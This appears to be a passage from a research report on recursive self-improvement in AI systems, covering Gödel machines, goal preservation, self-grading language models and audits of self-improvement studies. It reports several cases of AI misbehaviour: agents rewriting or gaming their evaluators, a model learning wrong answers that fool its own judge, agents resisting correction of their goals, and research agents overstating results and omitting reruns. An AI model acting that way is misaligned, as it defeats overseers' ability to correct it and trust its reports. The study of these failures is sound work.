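Other systems have started to change the model's weights. *HELIX* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent attempts tasks, a verifier checks the results, and the model trains on them. The system then rebuilds the harness to suit the new model. *Harness-S* (2026) uses a fixed set of harnesses to solve tasks that the basic agent fails, then trains the successful behaviour into a single model. This is closer to integration than adding another tool, because abilities that had depended on different harnesses end up in the same weights. But both systems rely on an external verifier, so neither sets its own criteria for improvement.

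## How a self-improving system decides what counts as an improvement

A change is an improvement only by some standard, so every self-improvement loop needs an evaluator. In the experiments with self-modifying agents, people supplied the tests, and the agents could not change them.

Suppose instead that the coding agent may also rewrite its evaluator, which counts the practice bugs fixed. The agent proposes a new evaluator that gives every version 100 points. If the new evaluator is used to score this proposal, the proposal will pass, since no actual count can beat 100. The old evaluator would reject it because it fixes no bugs. But the old evaluator would also give no points for adding a stricter test that checked whether each fix had broken something else. Using the current evaluator to judge its replacement can therefore block good replacements along with useless ones.

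### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the old standard the final say in the strictest possible way. His theoretical machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, statements it takes as given, which describe its hardware, its starting code, its utility function and whatever it knows about its environment. The machine then improves itself like this:

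1. The proof searcher writes a candidate rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than keeping the present code.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine switches. If not, the search continues.

The value of keeping the present code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected utility from 40 to 50, but the machine could expect to reach 80 by searching a little longer. Keeping the present code is then worth 80, so the machine cannot prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, but this holds only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and ability to find proofs. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a rewrite proved to be an improvement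 may still do harm.

The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. The utility function that people choose at the start therefore governs every later change. This procedure does not favour general intelligence. Schmidhuber points out that if the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

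Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine that requires proof also has to pass up changes that it cannot prove are improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that such an evaluator never accepts a false improvement, provided its proof system is sound, but misses infinitely many real ones.

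### When an agent keeps its utility function

Omohundro argued that systems tend to protect their present goals, and he illustrated this with a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. The person might be blissful as an addict, but may still think now that it would be a terrible life. Omohundro expected that systems would even lock copies of their utility functions in safe places.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent has a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and at each step it may replace either its policy or its utility function. It values the future as a discounted sum

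V = E[*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …]

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the utilities of successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The formula leaves open which utility function rates the later steps and which policy the agent expects to follow. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they settle this.

Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in its text interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Suppose also that the program averages 0.5 a step if it plays on, and that it would average only 0.1 in real reward after using the bug, because it would no longer care about winning. The three agents would then compare the options like this:

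| Agent | Utility function that rates the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of using the bug | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 10 | 5 |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will have then | 1 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it does not realise that its future self will play differently, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent which starts with an optimal policy will only change itself in ways that are equally good by its original utility function. It may make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

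The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the environment depend on the modifications. The proof covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic chess program could still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened.

Goal preservation can also prevent a system's judgement from improving. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent given the wrong utility function would resist people's attempts to correct the function. Some designs have the agent learn what people want by revising its utility function. A realistic agent would want to switch this learning off, because it judges the future by its current function and any revision would lead it to pursue something else. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility, and then it could be stuck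 with a false picture of the world.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro described three exceptions to goal preservation:

- The utility function refers to itself. An agent might, for example, want its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, which it can achieve only by changing what is stored.
- The utility function takes up a lot of memory. The agent may then delete parts that it never expects to use.
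- The agent wants to deter an enemy. It may give itself a real desire for costly revenge and reveal this to the enemy, which makes its threat credible. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

In each of Omohundro's exceptions, the agent changes its utility function because doing so raises its expected utility under the old one. An agent that adopts a desire for revenge to deter an enemy will retaliate if the enemy attacks anyway, even though retaliation is a waste by its original utility function. The exceptions therefore show that goals can change, but they give no reason to expect the new goals to be better.

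### Why a system has trouble trusting its successor

An agent that keeps its goals still has to judge whether a more capable successor will serve them. Systems that rely on proof to do this face a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's future decisions in advance, because if it could, it would have little need for a successor. It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the successor has the same axioms, this would also guarantee that whatever the machine itself can prove is true.

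Löb proved in 1955 that such a guarantee is unavailable. If a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true", then it can already prove X, even if X is false. A machine that could prove that all its own proofs were reliable could therefore also prove that 1 = 2, which would make its proofs worthless. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a machine considering a rewrite cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite is sound.

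The machine can often prove that a system with weaker axioms is sound, but a series of successors with ever weaker axioms is hardly self-improvement. It could also prevent the successor from acting and use it only to find proofs, which the machine could check itself, but that would give up most of the benefit of having a successor. The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty when evaluating a new proof searcher, because it has to show that the rewrites this searcher later accepts will be good. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds for any rewrite the machine proves useful, but there may be few such rewrites.

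Researchers have looked for ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could be 99% confident in its successor without proving anything.

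Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that certain agents would not prefer to modify themselves. The simplest proof concerns an agent that chooses all its future actions at once, in a world that rewards only outward behaviour. Such an agent gains nothing from self-modification, because it could have included the modified behaviour in its original plan. They find this unsatisfying, since an agent that has already made every decision is not really trusting a later self. Their first proof for an agent that chooses its actions one at a time assumes that these choices fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", and they then look for a more realistic one. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* says the resulting theorem still requires the agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, and tries to replace this requirement by allowing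 errors that shrink, on average, as the agent learns.

Even complete success would solve only part of the problem, because an agent with a bad evaluator could have good reasons to trust a successor with the same evaluator.

### What automatic tests can miss

Present-day self-modifying agents test their changes instead of proving them useful, so the Löbian obstacle does not stop them. But Moser and colleagues prove that any automatic test that must give an answer for every possible program will reject some real improvements or accept some changes that are not improvements.

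The proof constructs a program that the evaluator misjudges. The program contains a copy of the evaluator and uses it to evaluate itself. It then does its task badly if the evaluator would accept it and well if the evaluator would reject it, so the evaluator is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the evaluator doesn't help, and hiding the evaluator's code only makes such a program harder to find.

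A time limit blocks this trick, because a program that has to run the whole evaluator first will run out of time. Real loops have such limits, but they create another weakness. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes slightly too long on each, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5 but it can solve only five tasks, even though nobody was trying to fool the evaluator. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss.

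A test of present performance can also miss how a change affects future improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two systems with the same starting agent and the same first update, which improves performance. One system can then improve further, but nothing the other proposes has any effect. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns of a more serious case, in which an agent that can change which edits it accepts may keep performing well in the short term while making itself harder to correct later.

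### What more search does to an imperfect score

Most scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quality that people really want. A simple model shows what happens when a system searches harder for a high score. Let each candidate's score be

*S* = *Q* + *F*

where *Q* is its quality and *F* is a flaw that raises the score without making the candidate better. In a patch, the flaw might be code that suits the particular tests and nothing else. Suppose *Q* and *F* are independent and normally distributed, both with an average of 0, and that *Q* has a standard deviation of 1 and *F* of 2.

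Quality then has a variance of 1 and the flaw has a variance of 4, so the score has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Quality accounts for a fifth of the variance, so a candidate with score *S* has an expected quality of *S*/5 and an expected flaw of 4*S*/5. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner an expected score of about 5.6. For 10,000 draws, the figures are 3.85 standard deviations and about 8.6.

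| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's flaw | Highest quality among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Searching a hundred times as hard raises quality by 0.6 and the flaw by 2.4. Quality remains a fifth of the score. If the flaw does no harm, the extra search is still worthwhile. But if a unit of the flaw does more than a quarter as much harm as a unit of quality does good, the winner is worse than a candidate picked at random, and more search makes it worse still.

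The result also depends on how often extreme flaws occur. A few candidates might, for instance, mark every test as passed. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom can model such flaws, because it has much heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the flaw follows this distribution and its standard deviation stays at 2, the top-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected quality of about 0.6, and the top-scoring of 10,000 only about 0.14. The highest scores now come almost entirely from extreme flaws, so the expected quality of the top scorer rises over the first few candidates and then falls back towards the average. If quality had the heavier tail, the highest scores would come mostly from real quality, and searching through many candidates would be much safer.

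### Whether a system can repair its own evaluator

This assumes that the system keeps its faulty evaluator. A capable system might notice the fault and repair it, as scientists improve their instruments. It would have good reason to do so. If the system reduced the flaw's standard deviation from 2 to 1 in the normal model, the top-scoring of 100 candidates would have an expected quality of about 1.8, slightly better than the top-scoring of 10,000 with the old evaluator.

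Goal preservation does not prevent such a repair, and may even encourage it. Omohundro distinguished a chess program whose goal is to win games from one whose goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins. The first program has a reason to keep the register accurate. Similarly, a coding agent whose goal was working software would treat its test score only as evidence. If its highest-scoring patches kept failing in use, it would write better tests. This would improve the agent's judgement, even if nobody told it to make the change.

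The agent can make this repair because it has a further standard, whether the software works, and evidence about it from outside the test. The old scores alone would not have been enough. In the normal model, scores have a variance of 5 if quality has a variance of 1 and the flaw has a variance of 4, or if those two variances are swapped. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so the agent could score a million candidates without learning whether the differences in their scores came mostly from quality or mostly from the flaw.

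A second evaluator can help if its flaws are independent of the first one's. The two scores then vary together only because of quality. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, equals the variance of quality, so it would be 1 in one case and 4 in the other. But a flaw that both evaluators shared would also make the scores vary together, and the scores alone couldn't distinguish it from quality. Two copies of one language model probably share many flaws, which is a problem for systems that train on their own grades.

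Then the question arises of what should check the second evaluator. A third could do it, but the third would need checking too. In practice, this regress can stop at something that the system does not control and has reason to accept as evidence. How easily it stops depends on what the system is judging:

| What the system judges | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|
| Whether a program is faster | A clock, and a check that the output is unchanged |
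| Whether a patch works | New tests, and failures when people use the software |
| Whether a forecast is accurate | The event itself |
| Whether a research project is worthwhile | Its results, perhaps years later |
| Whether a final goal is worth pursuing | Another judgement about what matters |

Most of these judgements can eventually be checked against evidence, though it may come late or be hard to interpret. EURISKO depended on its user to correct its judgements, and Ren and colleagues say present-day agents still need better internal ways to evaluate themselves.

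Experiments may not be enough to correct an agent's final goals. An experiment can show an agent that defrauding pensioners will fail or cause misery, but this gives the agent a reason to stop only if it already cares about success or misery. An agent that cares about neither would need another standard, unless there are moral facts it could discover that would also move it to act.

Designers can build in a further standard from the start. Omohundro thought a fully rational system would foresee changes in its own concepts, such as the discovery that "green" should really be two colours, and that its idea of what is good would allow for them. Designers could similarly give an agent the fixed goal of doing what people want and leave it uncertain about what that is. Learning more would then serve its original utility function, so a realistic agent would have no reason to switch the learning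 off. It could correct its mistakes about what people want, but it could not learn from evidence about their wants whether those wants were worth serving.

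## What happens when systems train on their own judgements

A loop that retrains a model has to separate the model's good answers from its bad ones. People can do this, but human grading is slow and expensive, and some answers are too hard for people to grade. Many researchers have therefore let models grade their own answers and train on the ones they grade highest. A model's grading mistakes can then shape its next version.

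### Why self-grading can work

Self-grading can help because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check but may take an hour to solve. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation–verification gap and define it as

gap = quality of the answers the model keeps − quality of all its answers

where quality is the true average, such as the share of answers that are correct.

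Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts. When it judges its own attempts, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of those it keeps are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. If the model learns to imitate the attempts it kept, its success rate should rise to about 64%.

If the judge's mistakes are random, filtering keeps helping in the next round. But if the judge always accepts certain kinds of wrong attempt and rejects all other wrong ones, then after one round the model produces only attempts that the judge accepts. The filter removes nothing, so the gap is zero even though more than a third of the attempts are wrong.

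| Success rate | Judge errs at random | Judge always makes the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% |
| After one round | 64% | 64% |
| After two rounds | 83% | 64% |
| After three rounds | 93% | 64% |

Real models seem closer to the last column. Song and colleagues put four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, through repeated self-training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in all four. The researchers also examined the smallest model's range of answers and found that it had become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They suspect that it failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

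On some tasks, models gain little from filtering their own answers. On trivia questions, filtering improved Qwen-2 models' accuracy by less than one point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of small sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller models gained almost nothing, which suggests that the puzzles were too hard for them to check, even though sudoku is easy to check in principle.

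Song and colleagues also divided the gap by the room left for improvement, which in the example above gives 24/60, or 40%. With some grading methods, this relative gap rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model. More capable models could therefore achieve a larger share of the possible improvement by using their own judgement, at least before self-training began. But a fixed judge became less useful as the model it was judging became more capable, because that model's mistakes were harder to spot.

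### Sharpening what a model already knows

A model that learns only from its own output can't acquire information it never had. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes self-training as sharpening, which makes it easier for the model to reach good answers it already contains.

Because a language model writes one word at a time, it can contain an answer that it doesn't readily produce. Suppose a model begins a solution with algebra 60% of the time and with a diagram 40% of the time. After algebra, it is equally likely to finish in any of ten ways, so each algebraic solution has a probability of 6%. After the diagram, it finishes the same way nine times out of ten, so that solution has a probability of 36%. If the model always takes the most likely next step, it will start with algebra and miss its most probable solution.

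A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer can take an enormous search. Huang and colleagues approximated this search by having models write 50 answers to each question and keep the most probable one. This often gave better answers than choosing the most likely word at each step. They then trained some of the models on the kept answers, and those models retained much of the improvement when they answered only once. The filtering method they analysed works only if the original model is likely enough to produce good answers that some appear in the samples. They also show that deliberately exploring unusual answers can partly avoid this limit.

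Self-training can't add new information, but a model can still use it to work out consequences of what it already knows. Solving a sudoku adds no information in this sense, because the puzzle and the rules already determine the solution. A model might similarly derive a lot of new mathematics. But it can't learn by self-training how a new drug affects patients if its existing knowledge leaves the question open.

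Majority voting is an even simpler way for a model to grade itself. The model answers a question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three test sets the majority answer was right more often than a single answer, so a model could learn from the vote. It treats this difference as a generation–verification gap too. With three attempts that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time and the wrong attempts all agree, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Training on the vote therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer, and a model that always gave the same wrong answer would be marked correct every time.

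### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding models

In 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to improve the judge along with the answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-training then went like this:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts.
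2. It graded each answer out of five, three times over, and took the average.
3. Training made the model more likely to give its highest-graded answer to each prompt and less likely to give its lowest-graded one.
4. The new model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% before self-training to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model's own judgement improved much less, with its agreement with human rankings of paired answers rising from 78.7% before self-training to 81.7% afterwards. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that it was mainly making better use of knowledge it already had. They expected the gains to level off eventually.

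*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to keep the gains going by giving one model a third role. As an actor it answered prompts, as a judge it graded the answers, and as a meta-judge it compared pairs of its own gradings and picked the better one. The researchers used these comparisons to train the judge in the first two of four rounds. They ran the older method on the same model, Llama 3 8B, for comparison. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the length of the answers:

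| | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The older method had almost stopped improving by the fourth round, while the new one gained another four points. But a meta-judge can share the judge's flaws. Both were biased towards longer text, so the researchers had to add rules that favoured shorter answers and discarded very long gradings. The benchmark's grader was also a language model, so part of the gain may reflect a bias the models share.

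Neither method trained the judge on outside facts. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods had done poorly in mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer. This may expose more mistakes, but the model still has to recognise a bad step.

### When answers become more convincing but no more correct

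Self-training can also make a model's judgements of its own answers worthless. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K and made it answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou checked its answers against the correct ones but did not use the results in training.

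After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right to the judge. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. Accuracy then rose by three points and the judge's acceptance rate hardly moved, so rewarding the judge's approval had caused the problem.

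Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. A larger Qwen3 model accepted 77% of them, and a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree. Using the panel as the reward in training made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three at once. A fourth judge that had played no part in training also became more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. Judges that all rely on how plausible an answer looks tend to make the same mistakes.

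Zhou found a simple remedy, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the answer but did not have to commit to one first. It could solve about 93% of the problems by itself, so seeing a finished answer had evidently swayed it.

As that last figure also shows, a judge gains little from trying a problem first if it can't solve it, and on programming tasks the smallest judge became slightly worse. Zhou also used independently solved answers as the training reward. This stopped the judge from accepting convincing errors, but accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

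The failure is not inevitable. Only wrong answers can fool a judge, so the gap between its acceptance rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after self-training was only 9 points. In three of five runs with a Gemma model, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy. The danger is greatest on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are also where a self-improving system has the most to learn.

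### What published studies have tested

A judge's approval, like some other scores, can rise without real improvement. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate what happens when a loop tests 99 useless changes on a noisy benchmark and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. On average, it accepts about four of them and reports a gain.

Testing on new tasks can expose such a gain, and repeating the run can show whether a real gain was a fluke. To see how often researchers do this, Chen and colleagues searched for preprints up to 17 October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. They found 114 that reported running and evaluating a self-improvement loop, of which 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement. In 60% of those 90, researchers tested the final system on tasks that had played no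 part in selecting changes. In 22%, they ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results beyond the tasks used for development.

The true shares may be lower. An AI assistant did the first reading of every paper, and in a random sample it made far more mistakes than a human reader. After correction, the shares for the 22 sampled studies from this group were 45% and 14%. Where a test is missing, readers can't tell whether the system improved.

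In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers themselves reported gains during development that carried over only partly or not at all to a separate test. One robot-control system ran for 123 rounds and accepted only changes that passed several tests, but it never succeeded at the target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the region that its evaluator counted as reaching the target.

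### The swap test

Testing whether the improver itself got better requires a different experiment. If each round brings a bigger gain than the last, the improver may have become more skilful, or the system may have become easier to improve. Chen and colleagues give an example of two systems that both score zero, where any improver would add 10 points to the first and 80 to the second. If an early improver works on the first system and a later one works on the second, the later improver looks eight times as good, even if the two improvers are identical.

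A swap test can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers make two copies of one starting system and let the earlier improver work on one and the later improver on the other, with the same budget. They then compare the results on tasks that neither improver used. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only four ran a swap test. Seven others compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but not whether the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same start.

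The few results are mixed. In a system called MetaRSI, the later improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In STOP, a program that rewrites the code it uses to improve other code, the later improver did better with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. A third system, MASS, used one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its work improved when other language models judged it, but not on two benchmarks that graded it by running tests. Chen and colleagues describe an inconclusive comparison in a system called AIDE², where an improver discovered by the system scored 0.780 and one designed by people scored 0.782. They did not count the Hyperagents transfer experiment because it transferred the task agent along with the improver, although one version transferred only the improver.

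### Keeping only real improvements

Even a fair test becomes less reliable when a loop uses it repeatedly. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three ways a loop can adopt a useless change. The best of several candidates may have been lucky, a lucky result becomes more likely over many rounds of testing, and later candidates may adapt to the particular tasks in the test. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two but assume that nobody used earlier results from the same test to design the candidates.

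Their method, REUSE, limits what the loop can learn from the test. It reports to the improver only which candidate, if any, was promoted, and not the scores. To compare a candidate with the current system, REUSE counts the tasks that only one of them solves. It then calculates how likely the candidate's lead would be if the two were equally good, and promotes the candidate only if this probability is small enough.

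The limit becomes stricter as the run goes on, because the decisions themselves reveal a little about the test. Suppose the loop tries *K* candidates a round and has made *p* promotions before round *t*. The allowance for error in each comparison is then

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)]

where α is the accepted risk of making even one false promotion in the whole run, and C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. With eight candidates a round, there are about 80 million possible histories that lead to round 100 with three promotions. If α is 5%, the allowance for each comparison is then about 4 in 10 quadrillion.

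Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with a small language model that adjusted a program for classifying types of forest cover. They ran each method 30 times, for 200 rounds, and checked every promotion on 50,000 separate examples. These are some of the results with a test set of 2,000 examples:

| Promotion rule | Final gain in accuracy | Promotions per run | False promotions in all 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
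| Best candidate each round | 7.0 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| Population-based search | 6.7 points | 14.3 | 89 |
| Standard correction for many tests | 2.4 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.0 points | 3.2 | 0 |

In the population-based search, 20.7% of promotions were false. REUSE had none and still matched the best final result. Taking the best candidate each round led to 75 false promotions but did just as well in the end, so the mistakes evidently did little harm on this task. They would matter more in a loop where a bad change could do lasting damage.

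REUSE can also miss small improvements late in a run. If two versions differ on a tenth of the tasks, a candidate in round 100 after three promotions must be about 6 points better to pass reliably with 2,000 test tasks, or about 2.7 points better with 10,000. Its guarantee covers only the score it receives. If that score came from Zhou's judge, REUSE could correctly certify higher scores for versions that had only become better at convincing the judge.

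### When outside checks let judgement improve

An outside check can correct a judge by supplying information the judge lacks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well a language model found errors in answers based on a source text. The model found 61% of the errors without the text. With the text, it found 92% and raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied the wrong text, the model still found 76% of the errors, but false alarms rose by 69% because it flagged more overall. The benefit therefore depended on the text being relevant.

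Looking something up improves a single verdict, though, and may leave the judge no better at the next one. To improve its judgement, a system has to compare its verdicts with what happened and learn from the differences. The coding agent could predict which of its patches will pass, run the tests, and train on the predictions it got wrong.

Some systems now check new evaluators this way before using them. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together, compares each new evaluator with fixed tests or human labels. But Chen and colleagues point out that the system's own evaluator also helped grade its final results. Graded without that evaluator, its mathematical prover scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 scored by a prover designed by people. Of the 90 studies in the audit, 14 let the system change its own evaluator or tests, and eight of those reported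 no fixed outside reference.

The kind of check also limits what a system can learn from it. A system can learn to recognise valid proofs from a proof checker, which catches every invalid step, but not whether a theorem was worth proving. Unit tests are nearly as quick, but they catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Experiments can reveal mistakes nobody anticipated and provide information that self-training cannot. They are also slow and noisy, so a system's judgement is likely to improve fastest on questions a computer can settle.

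## Judging research and forecasts when feedback is scarce

A self-improving system also has to answer questions that no computer can settle quickly. The coding agent can test a patch in minutes, but it might also have to choose whether to spend the next three months on a better memory, a new way of planning, or another round of training. It would eventually find out whether the chosen project worked, but not what the other two would have achieved, because nobody would have tried them.

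Such decisions are also too rare to learn from quickly. Suppose 20% of the projects an ordinary researcher picks succeed, compared with 30% for one with better judgement. An observer would need about 290 projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes each, 290 bug fixes would take about a day, but 290 three-month projects, run ten at a time, would take more than seven years.

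Expert opinion is faster but unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained to predict acceptance would therefore learn partly from decisions that were due to chance.

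A system can do without good judgement when testing an idea takes little time and compute. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found adjustments he had missed. If one idea in a hundred is good, an agent that can test a hundred overnight hardly needs to know which to try first. But if each test requires a large training run, 99 failures could use up the whole budget. Karpathy doesn't expect the gains on measurable tasks to carry over smoothly to "softer" ones.

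### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on a problem whose experiments take a lot of computing. Each model had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPUs) and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

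On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. It achieved only 15% when compared at similar training times and without the part of the gain that came from breaking the terms of the task. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. This result may understate what Anthropic's models can do because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

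Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their records show that both understood this and did it anyway. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that they had little effect or that others had thought of them first. A self-improving system that relied on such reports would choose its next project using false information.

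Epoch then tried newer models, whose training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of the models matched the paper's score, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation. A bad early result may mean a poor idea or faulty code, and Fable 5.1 gave up on an idea that people had already made work.

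Epoch's experiment, however, compares models with SDPO, a research attempt that succeeded. SDPO is harder to match than an average researcher's work, and many human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a broader task: answering the central questions of two unpublished papers. They asked researchers who had written the originals to grade the results like conference submissions. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data received by a type of model that works on tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for GPUs.

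The researchers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detection paper got a 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistical problems such as a fault in the harness. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

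Both graders also thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. Because they began with the most ambitious hypothesis and worked down, they were left with the least interesting one. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detection agent tried a few signals, found none that worked, and argued that no such detector could exist, which its grader called "a huge leap".

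Abandoning a hypothesis too early is a failure to judge evidence. Suppose a small test has only a 30% chance of confirming a true hypothesis. An agent that drops every hypothesis after one failed test will discard about 70% of its true ones. Before dropping a hypothesis, the agent should ask how likely the test was to fail even if the hypothesis was true.

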